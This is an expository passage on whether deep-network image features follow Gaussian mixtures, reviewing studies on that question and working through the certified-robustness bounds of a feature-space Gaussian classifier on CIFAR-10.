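A trained network converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, before assigning a label. These features may match the two-Gaussian model better than pixels do. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* tracked the covariance of CIFAR-10 through the layers of several networks and found that, after training, the largest eigenvalues reflected the ten class means. In this respect the features resemble the two-Gaussian model, where the classes differ in their means.

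A mathematical argument also supports a Gaussian description. In *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data Behave as Gaussian Mixtures*, Seddik, Louart and colleagues (2020) studied features of pictures made by generative adversarial networks. When there are many features and many images, many standard classifiers behave as if the features came from a Gaussian mixture with the same means and covariances, even if the features aren't Gaussian. The result is for generated pictures, not photographs.

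Direct tests of ordinary networks are less favourable to the Gaussian assumption. *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021) tested the 2,048 features of Inception-v3, a Google image classifier, one at a time and found that they aren't Gaussian. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) projected features onto random directions and found the same for Inception, but the features of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, were closer to Gaussian. *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian* (Chapman and Farvardin, 2024) examined several convolutional networks and found feature distributions with long upper tails, which became longer in deeper layers.

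The classes also differ in shape. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020) found that one covariance can't describe the features of all classes, and gave each class its own. The two-Gaussian model uses the same covariance for both classes, which is why its best classifier is linear.

*Gaussian Latent Representations for Uncertainty Estimation using Mahalanobis Distance in Deep Classifiers* (2023) reports that a training method designed to make features more Gaussian cut their deviation from a Gaussian by more than half compared with a standard network. It is plausible that features fit a Gaussian better than pixels do, but the evidence is indirect because these studies compare features only with a Gaussian or with other features.

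### The budget in feature space

In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues built a robust classifier on this idea. They started with FARE-4, a version of CLIP's image encoder trained to resist attacks. They kept the encoder fixed and added layers that output 128 features, training only these layers to make each class's features roughly Gaussian. They then fitted one Gaussian per class and labelled each image by the best-fitting one, allowing for differences in covariance and class frequency.

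The classifier's ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.1%. Its certified accuracy is the share of images that it labels correctly and for which a formula rules out a successful attack. This was 84.5% when attacks could change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.25, 78.2% for 0.5 and 40.5% for 1. All classes passed Mardia's test, which checks whether skewness and tail weight match those of a Gaussian.

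The fit has to be very close for the paper's theorem to be useful. Let κ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the true distribution of the features is from the fitted mixture. Mardia's test doesn't estimate κ. Certified accuracy can be lower on the true distribution than on the mixture by up to √(κ/2), which is 10 percentage points for κ = 0.02. If the 128 features were independent and each added only 0.01 to κ, the total would be 1.28 and the possible loss 80 points.

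An attack on pixels also changes size when it passes through the encoder. If the encoder stretches small changes to a given image by at most a factor of L, such a change of Euclidean length r moves the features by at most Lr. The attack budget in feature space is therefore Euclidean and varies from image to image. Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate L by sampling rather than proving a limit, so their certificates are only as reliable as that estimate.

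The usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 is large when measured by Euclidean length. Changing each of an image's 3,072 values by that amount produces a perturbation of length 1.74, which exceeds the largest budget they tested on CIFAR-10. A certificate for length 1 covers L-infinity budgets only up to about 4.6/255.

The number of labelled examples needed again depends on a, the fraction of the class mean that a Euclidean attack can cancel. With 128 features, σ = d^(1/4) and a = 0.5, the earlier formula a²σ²/(1 − a²) gives about four examples before the sample-mean classifier's robust error falls below one half. As a approaches 1, the number grows without limit, and beyond 1 no amount of labelled data helps. An encoder trained to resist attacks lowers a by making L smaller. A few labelled examples can then be enough, but only because the encoder has already learned from a large collection of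 other images, which are not included in n.
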